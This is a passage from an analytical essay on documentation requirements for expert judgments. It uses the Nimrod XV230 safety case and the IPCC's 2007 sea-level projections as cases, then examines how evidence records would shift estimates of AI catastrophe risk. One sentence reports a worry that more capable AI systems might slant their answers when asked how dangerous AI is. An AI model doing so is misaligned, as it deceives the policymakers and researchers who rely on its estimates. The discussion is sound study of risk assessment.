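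The US courts reached a similar compromise when they protected drafts and kept the final report open, so an expert can change their mind in private without having to defend each version. Both arrangements make it harder for outsiders to find out who influenced a conclusion, which was Easton's main worry. The exceptions in the 2010 amendment partly address this, since the other side can still find out what a lawyer paid an expert and which facts and assumptions behind the final opinion came from the lawyer.

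## Two cases: the Nimrod safety case and the 2007 sea-level projections

Two well-documented failures show step by step how a documentation requirement can go wrong. Engineers and officials completed a safety case for the Nimrod, a military aircraft, without properly examining the hazard that later destroyed one of the planes. In the 2007 sea-level projections, climate scientists left a danger out of their main estimate because they couldn't find enough published research to put a number on it.

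### What a safety case is

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The operator of a lift might claim that the lift won't fall if the cable snaps, argue that emergency brakes will grip the rails, and offer as evidence a test in which the brakes held a full lift. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which guides operators of British military aircraft, follows the engineer Tim Kelly in warning that people often gather plenty of evidence but don't explain how it supports the claim.

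British law used to specify in detail how companies should control known dangers, but regulators couldn't keep up with new technology. From 1974 the law set goals instead, and operators in dangerous industries increasingly used safety cases to show how they met them. Offshore oil companies had to write safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, described a safety case as the means by which an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities". The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) likewise gives a safety case's primary purpose as helping the operator manage the site safely. The most important readers of a safety case should be the people who run the system, whereas an expert witness writes for a hostile lawyer.

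### The loss of XV230

The RAF had flown the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the government and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling, run back along the outside of the aircraft and seeped into a bay containing a very hot air duct. The manufacturers had fitted the duct in about 1969 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Most of the wreckage disappeared after the crash. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes the manufacturer, BAE Systems, as saying the cause "will never finally be determined". But Haddon-Cave had no doubt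 that the duct ignited the fuel, and British and American investigators had confirmed the main conclusions of an earlier military inquiry.

Regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. The Nimrod safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from Haddon-Cave's review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave describes how that happened in the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

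BAE Systems did most of the analysis. It left 40% of the hazards "open", many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work, and 30% "unclassified". The risk of fire from the hot duct, listed as hazard H73, was both open and unclassified. At meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished, and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without having read any of the reports. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod didn't read them carefully. The team later went through the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable".

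The finished document also contained plain errors about the aircraft, which the Military Aviation Authority's manual sets out:

| Safety case | Actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| Equipment would detect and suppress a fire in the bay | The bay had no such equipment |
| Crews used the hot duct only when starting the engines | They routinely used it throughout the flight |
| The duct had insulation | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing in others |
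| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 there was about one leak a fortnight |

The leak rate is a good example of false precision. If it was meant for a whole aircraft, about 3,000 aircraft would have to fly day and night to produce one leak a fortnight. If it was meant for each coupling separately, the gap would be smaller, but the Military Aviation Authority still describes the figure as far too optimistic.

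All of the missing information could have been put into words. Any member of the crew could have said that the duct was on during flights, and the mechanics knew about the leaks, but nobody asked them. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write the safety case and that very few people there knew it existed. They would have had trouble checking it anyway, because only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

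### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave traced these failures to an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved thought they were writing down something they already knew, so the work became a box-ticking exercise.

Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but a long safe record is most useful for predicting the future when the machine and its use stay the same. Part of the purpose of a safety case was to establish whether they had. The manufacturers had changed the Nimrod during that time, its parts were getting old, and by the late 1990s the RAF was using it more heavily. There had also been warnings, including a rupture of the hot duct on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished.

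The form of a safety case may have made the assumption harder to question. Haddon-Cave complained that people write safety cases to argue that an aircraft is safe when they should be asking what could make it unsafe. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case had four years to gather supporting reasons, but Koriat's experiments suggest that listing such reasons does little to reduce overconfidence.

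The requirement did get the fatal hazard listed, though, as H73, and the reports showed that nobody had dealt with it. If the ministry's team or its adviser had read them, they would have had a good chance of noticing. The process failed mainly after that, when several organisations each took the paperwork as a sign that another had thought the hazards through.

It's less clear how much the requirement was to blame. The ministry was reorganising and cutting costs at the same time, with a target of 20% in five years for its logistics branch. Haddon-Cave thought this pressure had made safety a lower priority. The dangerous design was also much older than 2002, and no one had corrected it when there was no safety case to write. The document may still have done some harm, since anyone who wrongly believed the fire equipment existed had less reason to worry about the bay.

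Haddon-Cave was confident that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. This is plausible because hazard H73 was already on the list, but he knew where the fire had started, while the safety case's authors had many other hazards to consider. Even with a better safety case, somebody would still have had to agree to spend money or stop using the duct.

### Why the review kept safety cases

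Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", yet he recommended that the military go on using them. In the 2017 speech he called them invaluable when people use them properly. His complaints were about how the military produced them:

- Outside consultants wrote them, sometimes without having visited the aircraft, and made them long partly to justify the bill.
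- They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.
- Auditors checked the process and not the substance.
- Nobody opened them again once they were finished.

Extra entries can dilute the warnings, as they seemed to in Agoglia's experiment with auditors.

Many of these complaints were old. Lord Cullen had heard similar ones at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Michael Power made much the same criticism of auditing in general.

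Haddon-Cave wanted the military to write its own safety cases, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He wanted them to be short, easy to read and in proportion to the danger, supported by a single register of risks. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that writers wouldn't start by assuming the aircraft were safe. In a statement that December (Haddon-Cave, *Nimrod Review*, 2009), he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

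The evidence on how well the remedy has worked is mixed. The military now has a separate aviation regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, which refuses to issue a template that people could fill in "with minimal critical analysis". But the regulator also admits that safety cases have too often collected evidence without connecting it to the claim, and that its own audits found people didn't understand how to develop a good one. The new name didn't last, and the regulator's manual still calls the documents safety cases. Changing who writes and reads the record probably does more than changing its title, but the manual gives no figures on whether hazards now get caught more often.

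### A range with something left out

In 2007 the IPCC, whose confidence ratings were discussed earlier, projected how much higher the sea would be in the 2090s than at the end of the twentieth century. RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, reproduces the table. It has a row for each of six emissions scenarios, from which these are the lowest, a middle one and the highest:

| Scenario | Projected rise |
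|---|---|
| B1 | 0.18–0.38 m |
| A1B | 0.21–0.48 m |
| A1FI | 0.26–0.59 m |

People usually quote the two extremes together, as 0.18 to 0.59 m. These figures excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", a caveat given in the column heading.

An ice sheet can lose ice by melting at the surface or by flowing into the sea. While the IPCC was preparing its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), new observations showed that the flow of glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica had sped up. But the report acknowledges that scientists had no models of some of the key processes. Its summary for policymakers therefore said that the sea-level projections left out the full effects of changes in ice flow because the published literature gave no basis for including them.

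The authors assumed that the recent acceleration would go on adding water at the same rate, and they also calculated two alternatives. If the extra flow was a temporary adjustment that faded over the coming century, the projected rise would be 0.02 m lower. If it grew in proportion to global warming, the top of the range would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 m, from 0.59 m to as much as 0.79 m. The projection could therefore be too low by much more than it could be too high, but the authors felt unable to say how likely each alternative was, and they included only the steady-rate assumption in the table.

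The report also had a caveat in words. GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century* quotes the IPCC as saying that "larger values cannot be excluded" and that it could give neither a best estimate nor an upper bound. The report therefore disclosed the danger both in words and in a worked example, and omitted it only from the numbers that most people would repeat.

### How the authors got there

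O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, interviewed people involved and studied the IPCC's documents to find out why the West Antarctic estimate had disappeared. The previous report, in 2001, had judged that the ice sheet would be stable until 2100 and had given a highly uncertain maximum rate of loss for later centuries. The new observations undermined the judgment that the ice sheet was stable and cast doubt on the models behind the maximum rate. The scientists published fewer numbers than before, although they had more reason to worry.

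The new data were the main cause, as the authors agreed. But O'Reilly and colleagues also say that the way the IPCC had organised its chapters and chosen its writing teams made the uncertainty harder to handle. None of the interviewees mentioned pressure to reach a consensus.

Other IPCC authors made a different decision. Those who assessed climate sensitivity, the amount of warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, showed the whole spread of plausible values with probabilities. A separate working group gave a range for the ice sheets' combined long-term contribution and rated its confidence in it. This suggests that the IPCC's rules would have allowed the ice-flow authors to publish a wide, poorly supported range, which they chose not to do.

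Scientists' habits may explain part of that choice. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012) argue that norms such as restraint and moderation lead climate scientists towards "erring on the side of least drama", and use the West Antarctic ice sheet as one example. However, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer co-wrote that paper, so it isn't independent support for their account.

The case combines a change in judgment with a selection effect. The new observations reasonably made the experts less certain. They would normally have given a wider range as a result, but removing the number hid from readers how wide they thought that range should be.

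### How readers took it

Many readers remembered the numbers and forgot the caveat, according to O'Reilly and colleagues. The 2001 report's range had gone up to 0.88 m, so a top figure of 0.59 m looked like good news, and RealClimate had to correct press reports that the IPCC had lowered its projection. Three years later, the description of a graphic by Pravettoni (2010), in *Global sea-level rise*, still began by stating without qualification that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 cm by 2100, and mentioned the missing ice in the next sentence. GRID-Arendal's chart was clearer, because it added a paler section to the projection bar for the ice that the models had left out, to show that the range was incomplete.

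The climate scientist Judith Curry, who reprinted much of O'Reilly's paper in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012), blamed the report for failing to confront its differences from the previous one. US intelligence tradecraft standards require analysts to explain such changes. A sentence such as "our top figure is lower because it leaves out ice that we now think may be more dangerous" would have been hard to misread.

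Curry would have included every plausible scenario, even rough calculations, and described in words how likely each was. O'Reilly and colleagues also suggest that the authors could have published the range of possible numbers and stressed that experts disagreed about it. But they accept that the authors may have been right not to force an agreement. The 2001 report shows the risk of assuming that a number is always better. It concluded that West Antarctica would stay stable, but that conclusion held only until the next set of observations.

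### The separate projection of 2021

By its 2021 report, the IPCC was publishing numbers for these processes separately from its main projections. The main projections included only processes in which the IPCC had at least medium confidence, and gave a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 m by 2100 under very high emissions. A second set, labelled low confidence, allowed for much faster ice loss. In the summary for policymakers, the IPCC warned that it couldn't rule out a rise approaching 2 m by 2100.

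The second set of projections drew partly on expert elicitation, in which researchers systematically question specialists where data and models are insufficient. The elicitation used Roger Cooke's method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. Judgments with no basis in a published model could now enter the report because a published study had collected and tested them. They still had to be documented, and the experts' answers became part of the record. However, experts who do well on the test questions may not be better at predicting what ice sheets will do by 2100, and nobody can check yet.

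The other main source was a model in which tall cliffs of ice collapse under their own weight. *The Ronne Ice Shelf survived the last interglacial* explains that most models predict Antarctica will add only a few tens of centimetres to sea level by 2200, even with very high emissions, while this one reaches 5 m. Averaging the two predictions would give a figure that neither side believes, so there is a good case for printing them separately.

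New evidence can change a low-confidence label. *From short-term uncertainties to long-term certainties in the future evolution* notes that the IPCC had low confidence in its assessment of Antarctica over the coming centuries, then gives probabilities from two ice-sheet models checked against observations. It concludes that very strong warming early in this millennium would make the eventual collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet virtually certain. As such evidence comes in, later assessors can move a finding from one set of projections to the other, and the change is easier to see than it would be with only the first set.

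Readers may still misunderstand the confidence rating. Kause found that even IPCC experts let such ratings change how they read a probability, so an official might take "low confidence" to mean "unlikely" and plan for 1 m. But the official would at least have seen the larger number.

### What a single case can establish

A single case can disprove a general claim. The loss of XV230 showed that a completed safety case does not guarantee that anyone has thought about the hazards in it. A case can also show how a failure happened and suggest where to intervene. The Nimrod case suggests asking the adviser to prove that they have read the reports, and the IPCC case suggests putting the caveat inside the chart.

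A single case study doesn't show how often such failures happen. We know about the Nimrod's safety case in such detail because an aircraft crashed and a barrister went through the files. There may be equally careless safety cases for machines that have never caught fire, and nobody has any reason to investigate them. We also don't see the successes, because if a good safety case led an engineer to reroute a pipe in time, there would be no crash and probably no public inquiry. To estimate the rates, a regulator could choose safety cases at random and pay independent engineers to look for hazards missing from them.

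The two cases also don't show what would have happened with no documents at all. The Nimrod allows a partial comparison, because it had flown with the same duct for three decades before safety cases were required. But the worst of the cuts and the heaviest use in Afghanistan came after the requirement, so it wasn't the only thing that changed. For sea level, the working group that did publish a range is a closer comparison, since it worked within the same institution and with much of the same science. O'Reilly and colleagues thought researchers would need to study many more such cases, and how policymakers used each report, before deciding which approach works better.

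## What required evidence records would do to AI risk estimates

Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe range from unexplained percentages given in interviews to the results of risk models with dozens of documented inputs, so a documentation requirement would change some estimates far more than others.

### Which estimates come with reasons now

The AI risk estimates that reach most people are brief personal judgments. Axios reports that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". AI researchers call such a figure p(doom), and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says there is no standard method for calculating it.

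A few people publish their reasons without being required to. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* explains why that estimate has risen from 3.38% in just over a year. Two decimal places are false precision, but readers can follow the change in judgment and decide whether they agree with it.

Surveys often collect only numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) describes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Nobody can tell from the numbers whether a researcher who answered 0% and one who answered 70% disagree about the technology or about what counts as disempowerment.

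The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records), also collects reasons. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed 1.7 million words of them. A later survey, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked for the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, which is much clearer than asking about "doom". Openness has already helped the institute correct its work. According to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*, an outside reader published a breakdown of an error in how a question was framed, and the institute revised its report. The reader needed the question's wording to do this, but not necessarily the experts' reasons.

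*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. For 18 of these, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10% if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Giving reasons was optional, and the researchers removed names before showing the reasons to the panel.

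Those optional reasons kept the experts' low ratings for the risk of harm to AI systems themselves from being misread as a judgment that such harm hardly matters. Their comments showed that they had struggled to apply a scale designed for harm to people, so Saeri and colleagues left the ratings out of their main figures.

Even without a documentation requirement, only 163 of the 826 experts whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track completed the survey. They warn that volunteers may be more worried about AI than other experts. To save time, they also filled in each participant's earlier answers in the later rounds. Bonner and Majors got auditors to overlook changes in the same way.

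Quantitative risk models come with the fullest records. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed on cyberattacks. Experts estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage. For each quantity, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They also discuss their reasoning with the panel. Building one model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the risk being modeled.

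Breaking an estimate into parts can also lose tacit knowledge, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. An expert may have a good sense of how often a government's hackers get into a network without being able to list every way in, and a model built from the listed ways leaves out the rest.

Such a model can look more precise than it is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where experts doubted that extra detail is worth having when data are poor. Most current models also assume that their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, has about a 3% chance of succeeding if the steps are independent, but a 50% chance if a single skill decides all five. A record could document each step carefully and still miss this dependence.

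### What laws and companies require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on the companies that sign it to estimate and model "systemic" risks. It calls for state-of-the-art methods but doesn't define them, according to Jackson and colleagues. They say California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, likewise calls for developers to assess risks but largely leaves the method open.

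These duties apply to companies, so they don't cover a percentage that a scientist gives to a newspaper. Evan Hubinger, for example, works at Anthropic but posted his figure of over 10% online as his own view. The case is harder when a company consults twenty experts for its official risk assessment, but nothing in Jackson and colleagues' account of the two rules suggests that it would have to record each expert's probability as well as the combined result.

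Murray and colleagues explain that companies' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, such as helping with a cyberattack, rather than for the probability of harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that published risk estimates largely measure capabilities, which are only one input to a risk.

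Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also begun to use safety cases, like the one the Nimrod had, and some researchers want to attach a probability to each claim in them. The claims would have to be much more certain than the conclusion they support. If a case needs ten independent claims to be true and each is 95% certain, the conclusion is only about 60% certain. A safety case also covers a particular system, while Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% covers AI that nobody has built yet.

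Many organisations lack much simpler records. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

### Should an unexplained probability count?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think that governments should disregard estimates like these. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask to see the evidence. People are free to ignore a tip on a horse race, but a government that restricts what they may do because of a probability owes them an explanation, which only the forecaster can provide.

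An insurer can explain an estimate by pointing to thousands of past accidents. Astronomers can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate how often large ones happen. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of AI extinction have neither past cases nor a reliable theory, so their probabilities are guesses.

They also think a good track record wouldn't help much. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before anyone could reliably tell from their Brier scores which was better.

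That number is so large partly because the two forecasters are predicting different events, so one may get luckier questions. If they both forecast the same 800 events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, the better forecaster would score better about 95% of the time. Researchers could run a tournament of that size, but they would have trouble finding 800 suitable questions, and skill at answering them might not carry over to predicting human extinction.

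Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at a case where forecasters did explain themselves, a 2022 tournament on existential risk. AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but the organisers reported that few people changed their minds. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Their written reasons struck Narayanan and Kapoor as ordinary speculation, for example that AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. The records didn't make the estimates convincing, but they did allow Narayanan and Kapoor to explain what was missing.

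Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to keep publishing, but with a clear account of the process and evidence behind each forecast, and they want policymakers to ignore surveys that present only combined numbers. However, they put the burden of proof on people who favour restricting AI. A documentation requirement that followed this advice would demand records for high estimates but not for low ones, so the published average would fall even if both sides had equally good evidence. There may be good reasons to demand more from people who want to limit others' freedom, but those reasons concern what governments may do, not how likely a catastrophe is. A reader commented on their essay that if the forecasts are this unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

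*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that people make forecasts whether or not they use numbers, and that a word like "negligible" only makes those forecasts harder to interpret. It also defends using numbers for events with few precedents. In mid-December 2021, when about 100 people had answered, Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The figure was 70% by 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded on 24 February. The numbers alone would have given someone a useful warning. But this is one example, picked after the event, and there have been many more invasions than AI catastrophes.

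The reply also shows, by accident, that writing down the parts of an estimate can expose an error that the final number alone would hide. In its example, a hypothetical sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. The sceptic gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack that uses AI to shut down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, so the sceptic's estimate should already be at least ten times higher.

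Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophes but concludes that expert judgment may be the best evidence available. On this view, throwing out the judgments would leave policymakers to make the same decision with less information.

Both sides want experts to reveal more about the basis for their estimates, and they disagree mainly about estimates that experts can't explain. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, an unexplained hunch about the overall chance of extinction deserves very little weight, because nobody has had feedback on that question. The hunch can still be informative about the person who holds it. If someone in charge of safety research at an AI company puts the danger above 10%, a regulator has good reason to ask what that person has seen, even if the figure is close to worthless as a measurement.

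### How selection could move the average

The numbers in this example are invented. Twenty experts estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Twelve have evidence they can cite, and their estimates average 4%. The other eight rely on tacit judgment, and their estimates average 20%. An institution then introduces a documentation requirement. Ten of the twelve and two of the eight meet it. Within each group, those who meet the requirement have the same average estimate as those who don't, and nobody changes their estimate.

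| | Citable evidence | Tacit judgment | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 12 experts, 4% | 8 experts, 20% | 10.4% |
| Published | 10 experts, 4% | 2 experts, 20% | 6.7% |
| Everyone, averages swapped | 12 experts, 20% | 8 experts, 4% | 13.6% |
| Published, averages swapped | 10 experts, 20% | 2 experts, 4% | 17.3% |

The same rule lowers the mean by 3.7 percentage points in one case and raises it by 3.7 in the other. The experts with citable evidence make up 60% of the full group but 83% of the published group. The change in the mean is the increase in their share multiplied by the gap between the two averages: 0.233 × (4 − 20) = −3.7. If both groups met the requirement equally often, or held the same views on average, the mean wouldn't change.

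Readers would see the same fall from 10.4% to 6.7% if all twenty had published and the eight had lowered their average from 20% to 10.7%.

Reporting the median wouldn't solve the problem. If every expert's estimate equaled their group's average, the median would be 4% both before and after the rule. It would be stable only because the eight worried experts' higher estimates didn't affect it even before the rule.

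Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth for AI. People who fear losing control of AI have no past case to cite, but people who are relaxed because new technologies have usually turned out fine may be relying on a hunch that is just as hard to document.

Jackson and colleagues describe cybersecurity as relatively rich in evidence, though its data are still poor, and note that loss of control over AI has no historical precedents. Experts could therefore document their estimates of cyberattack risk more easily than their estimates of loss-of-control risk. A summary limited to well-documented estimates might cover cyberattacks thoroughly and barely mention loss of control, the danger that worries many experts most.

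### When a machine writes the reasons

Language models could remove most of the work of documenting judgments. Kauk asked 241 models the 2023 survey question, many at several settings and all in repeated runs, to study the models' own estimates. The runs all started on one day in November 2026 and produced 3,220 valid answers, each of which was supposed to include a justification of up to 150 words. A human panel would need months to write that many justifications.

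The models' estimates varied far less than the human researchers' did. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. More reasoning barely changed the estimate, although the most intensive setting raised the top of the models' stated range by 2.7 percentage points. 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or something similar. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. If so, treating them as 241 more opinions would count many human opinions twice.

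Experts who ask a model to draft their records could adopt its estimate as well as its wording. Their estimates might then cluster around 10% without anyone having learned anything. Their judgments would have changed for the worse, and readers might mistake the change for a growing consensus. Kauk's study involved no human experts, so it can't show how often this would happen.

When a model can write records quickly, a record is also weaker evidence of thought. If an informed expert needs an hour to write a good record and a bluffer needs a week, the fact that a record exists is some evidence that the expert is informed, but it is almost none if a model can write the record for either of them in a minute. Readers can still check the sources and the arithmetic, perhaps with a model's help. But a model can find genuine sources to support almost any number, and readers can't tell from the list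 whether the expert read them before choosing the number.

On the other hand, the models could reduce the selection effect. Suppose a model interviews the eight tacit experts in the invented example and helps six of them meet the requirement, instead of two. The published mean becomes (10 × 4 + 6 × 20) / 16 = 10%, close to the 10.4% for the whole group. This is a real gain if the model helped the experts find reasons they already had, but if it made the reasons up, the records are false even though the mean is about right.

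Machine-written reasons are more informative when the estimate is the machine's own. Lorenz and Fritz had models predict how well AI systems would do on cybersecurity tests, and sometimes hid the names of the systems and the tests. Without the names, the predictions were close to useless, and the rationales were extrapolations from patterns in the numbers. With the names, the rationales covered what each system could do. A reader of the rationales could therefore have told the well-informed predictions from the others. Even then, the models' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test.

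Requiring evidence records could also favour AI forecasters over human ones. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents political forecasts from experts, a forecasting community and AI systems, but includes written reasoning only from the AI systems. A rule that admitted only forecasts published there with reasons would exclude the human forecasts.

Jackson and colleagues consider it circular to ask AI systems how dangerous AI is, and they warn that more capable systems might slant their answers. Some of the workshop participants still wanted to find out whether models could stand in for experts, because few people understand both AI and the relevant danger.

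An institution that allows machine drafts could check whether experts read them by planting a wrong source or a reversed argument and seeing whether the expert corrects it before signing. The institution would then remove any planted error the expert missed. Murray and colleagues tried something similar with a cybersecurity expert. They sent him twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified along with their rationales, and he objected to all three. One reviewer's result doesn't prove that the method works, and experts should know in advance that their drafts may contain planted errors.

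### Designs that could limit the costs

Experts could send their reasoning confidentially to an independent body that checks it and publishes only the estimate and a summary. Participants in Jackson's workshop pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because companies hesitated to share information directly with regulators. They also suggested legal protection for people who reveal a danger before anyone has a fix, and different levels of access for different readers, since a detailed attack scenario might help an attacker. US courts protect experts' drafts for similar reasons. However, the public would have to trust the body, and confidentiality wouldn't help experts who have no reasons to write down. It should therefore reduce defensive documentation more than it reduces the loss of tacit judgments.

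Evidence records could include an "unarticulated judgment" entry, where an expert could write that the listed evidence supports 9% but their own estimate is 15% because of something they can't explain. They would also note what the hunch is about and any feedback they have had on similar hunches. Readers could then use either number.

Risk models can already include an expert's hunch as a "leak" term, which covers causes that nobody has listed. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. Suppose that a model has two independent routes to a disaster, with chances of 1% and 2%. Together they give about 3%. If an expert adds a 5% chance of some unlisted route, the total rises to 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95), or 7.8%. Because the hunch has its own term, readers can see that it accounts for more than half of the total.

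Experts could abuse the entry by attributing their entire estimates to it. The institution could discourage this by publishing how much of each estimate the entry accounts for, and by giving that part less weight when the expert has had no feedback on similar judgments.

**Short forms.** Lohn wants policymakers to ask not only how probable an event is, but also how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Whatever remains is ignorance. To illustrate, Lohn imagines a die with only three of its six sides visible, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for a star is 1/6, the evidence against it is 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance. Someone who has to name a single probability might reasonably say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

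A single probability doesn't show how much an expert knows. An expert who says 25% might assign 0.25 to evidence for a catastrophe, 0.75 to evidence against it and nothing to ignorance. Another who says 25% might assign 0.001 to evidence for, 0.003 to evidence against and 0.996 to ignorance. In both cases a quarter of the evidence points to a catastrophe, but the second expert admits to knowing almost nothing.

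These questions take little time to answer, so they should drive away fewer experts than a full report would. But a figure like 0.996 is falsely precise, and the answers contain no sources, so readers still can't tell whether two experts are relying on the same book. A slightly longer form could also ask for the most important source, the best argument against the estimate, and an event that would change it. The last question follows a suggestion from Jackson's workshop that modellers track their assumptions and update when one fails, not only at fixed dates. When experts repeat the exercise, they should probably start with a blank form.

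In the invented example, readers see twelve estimates with a mean of 6.7%. If they also know that eight experts gave no acceptable record, they can work out that the mean for all twenty lies between 4% (if the missing estimates are all 0%) and 44% (if they are all 100%). That range is almost too wide to be useful, but publishing the number of withheld estimates would stop anyone from reading 6.7% as the view of the whole group.

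The institution could do much better by collecting all twenty estimates at the start and reporting that the twelve documented ones average 6.7% and the eight undocumented ones average 16%. The IPCC similarly reports its low-confidence projection of sea-level rise separately. Nobody has to write anything more, and readers who agree with Narayanan and Kapoor can ignore the undocumented estimates.

Collecting every number and publishing two averages seems like the best first step, because it takes little effort and lets readers see the selection effect directly. Short forms would add some of the benefits of a record. Full, confidential records take so much effort that an institution might reserve them for the few questions where experts disagree most and a decision depends on the answer.

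### An experiment to separate the two effects

Researchers could find out what a requirement does by assigning it at random:

1. Ask every expert privately for the chance of a clearly defined catastrophe by a fixed date.
2. Invite all of them to publish an estimate, but require a randomly chosen half to attach an evidence record that reviewers accept.
3. Ask everyone privately again, including people who chose not to publish and people whose records the reviewers rejected.

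The researchers should pay experts for the final answer whether or not they published, and keep the private answers from the reviewers. Here are some invented results:

| | No requirement | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Final private mean, everyone | 10% | 9% |
| Final private mean, those who published | 10% | 7% |
| Published mean | 10% | 6% |

The published means differ by four percentage points. One point is a change in judgment, because writing a record lowered the average private estimate from 10% to 9%. Two points are a selection effect, because the experts who published had an average private estimate of 7%, compared with 9% for the whole group. The last point comes from experts who published a lower number than they believed.

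The experiment would have to be fairly large because experts disagree so much. Kauk puts the standard deviation of the AI researchers' estimates at 23 percentage points. With that much variation, researchers would need about 600 experts in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.7-point change in judgment. Comparing experts' second private answers with their first would cut this to about 115 in each half, if the two answers have a correlation of 0.9. Detecting a selection effect of the same size would take about 200 experts under the requirement, if 60% of them published. Both halves together would then need about 400 experts, which is more than Saeri and colleagues recruited but well below the 1,321 who answered the 2023 survey.

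Asking for a private estimate first might make experts reluctant to change it. The researchers could test this by skipping that question for some randomly chosen experts. They could also let half of those who write records use a language model, and see whether more of them satisfy the reviewers and whether their private estimates move towards 10%.

None of this would show whether records make estimates more accurate. Testing that would require the experts to also forecast, under the same rules, events that researchers can check within a year or so. LEAP already includes questions about financial losses from cybercrime and about when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. Better forecasts on such questions would be encouraging, but they wouldn't prove that the estimates of catastrophe had improved.

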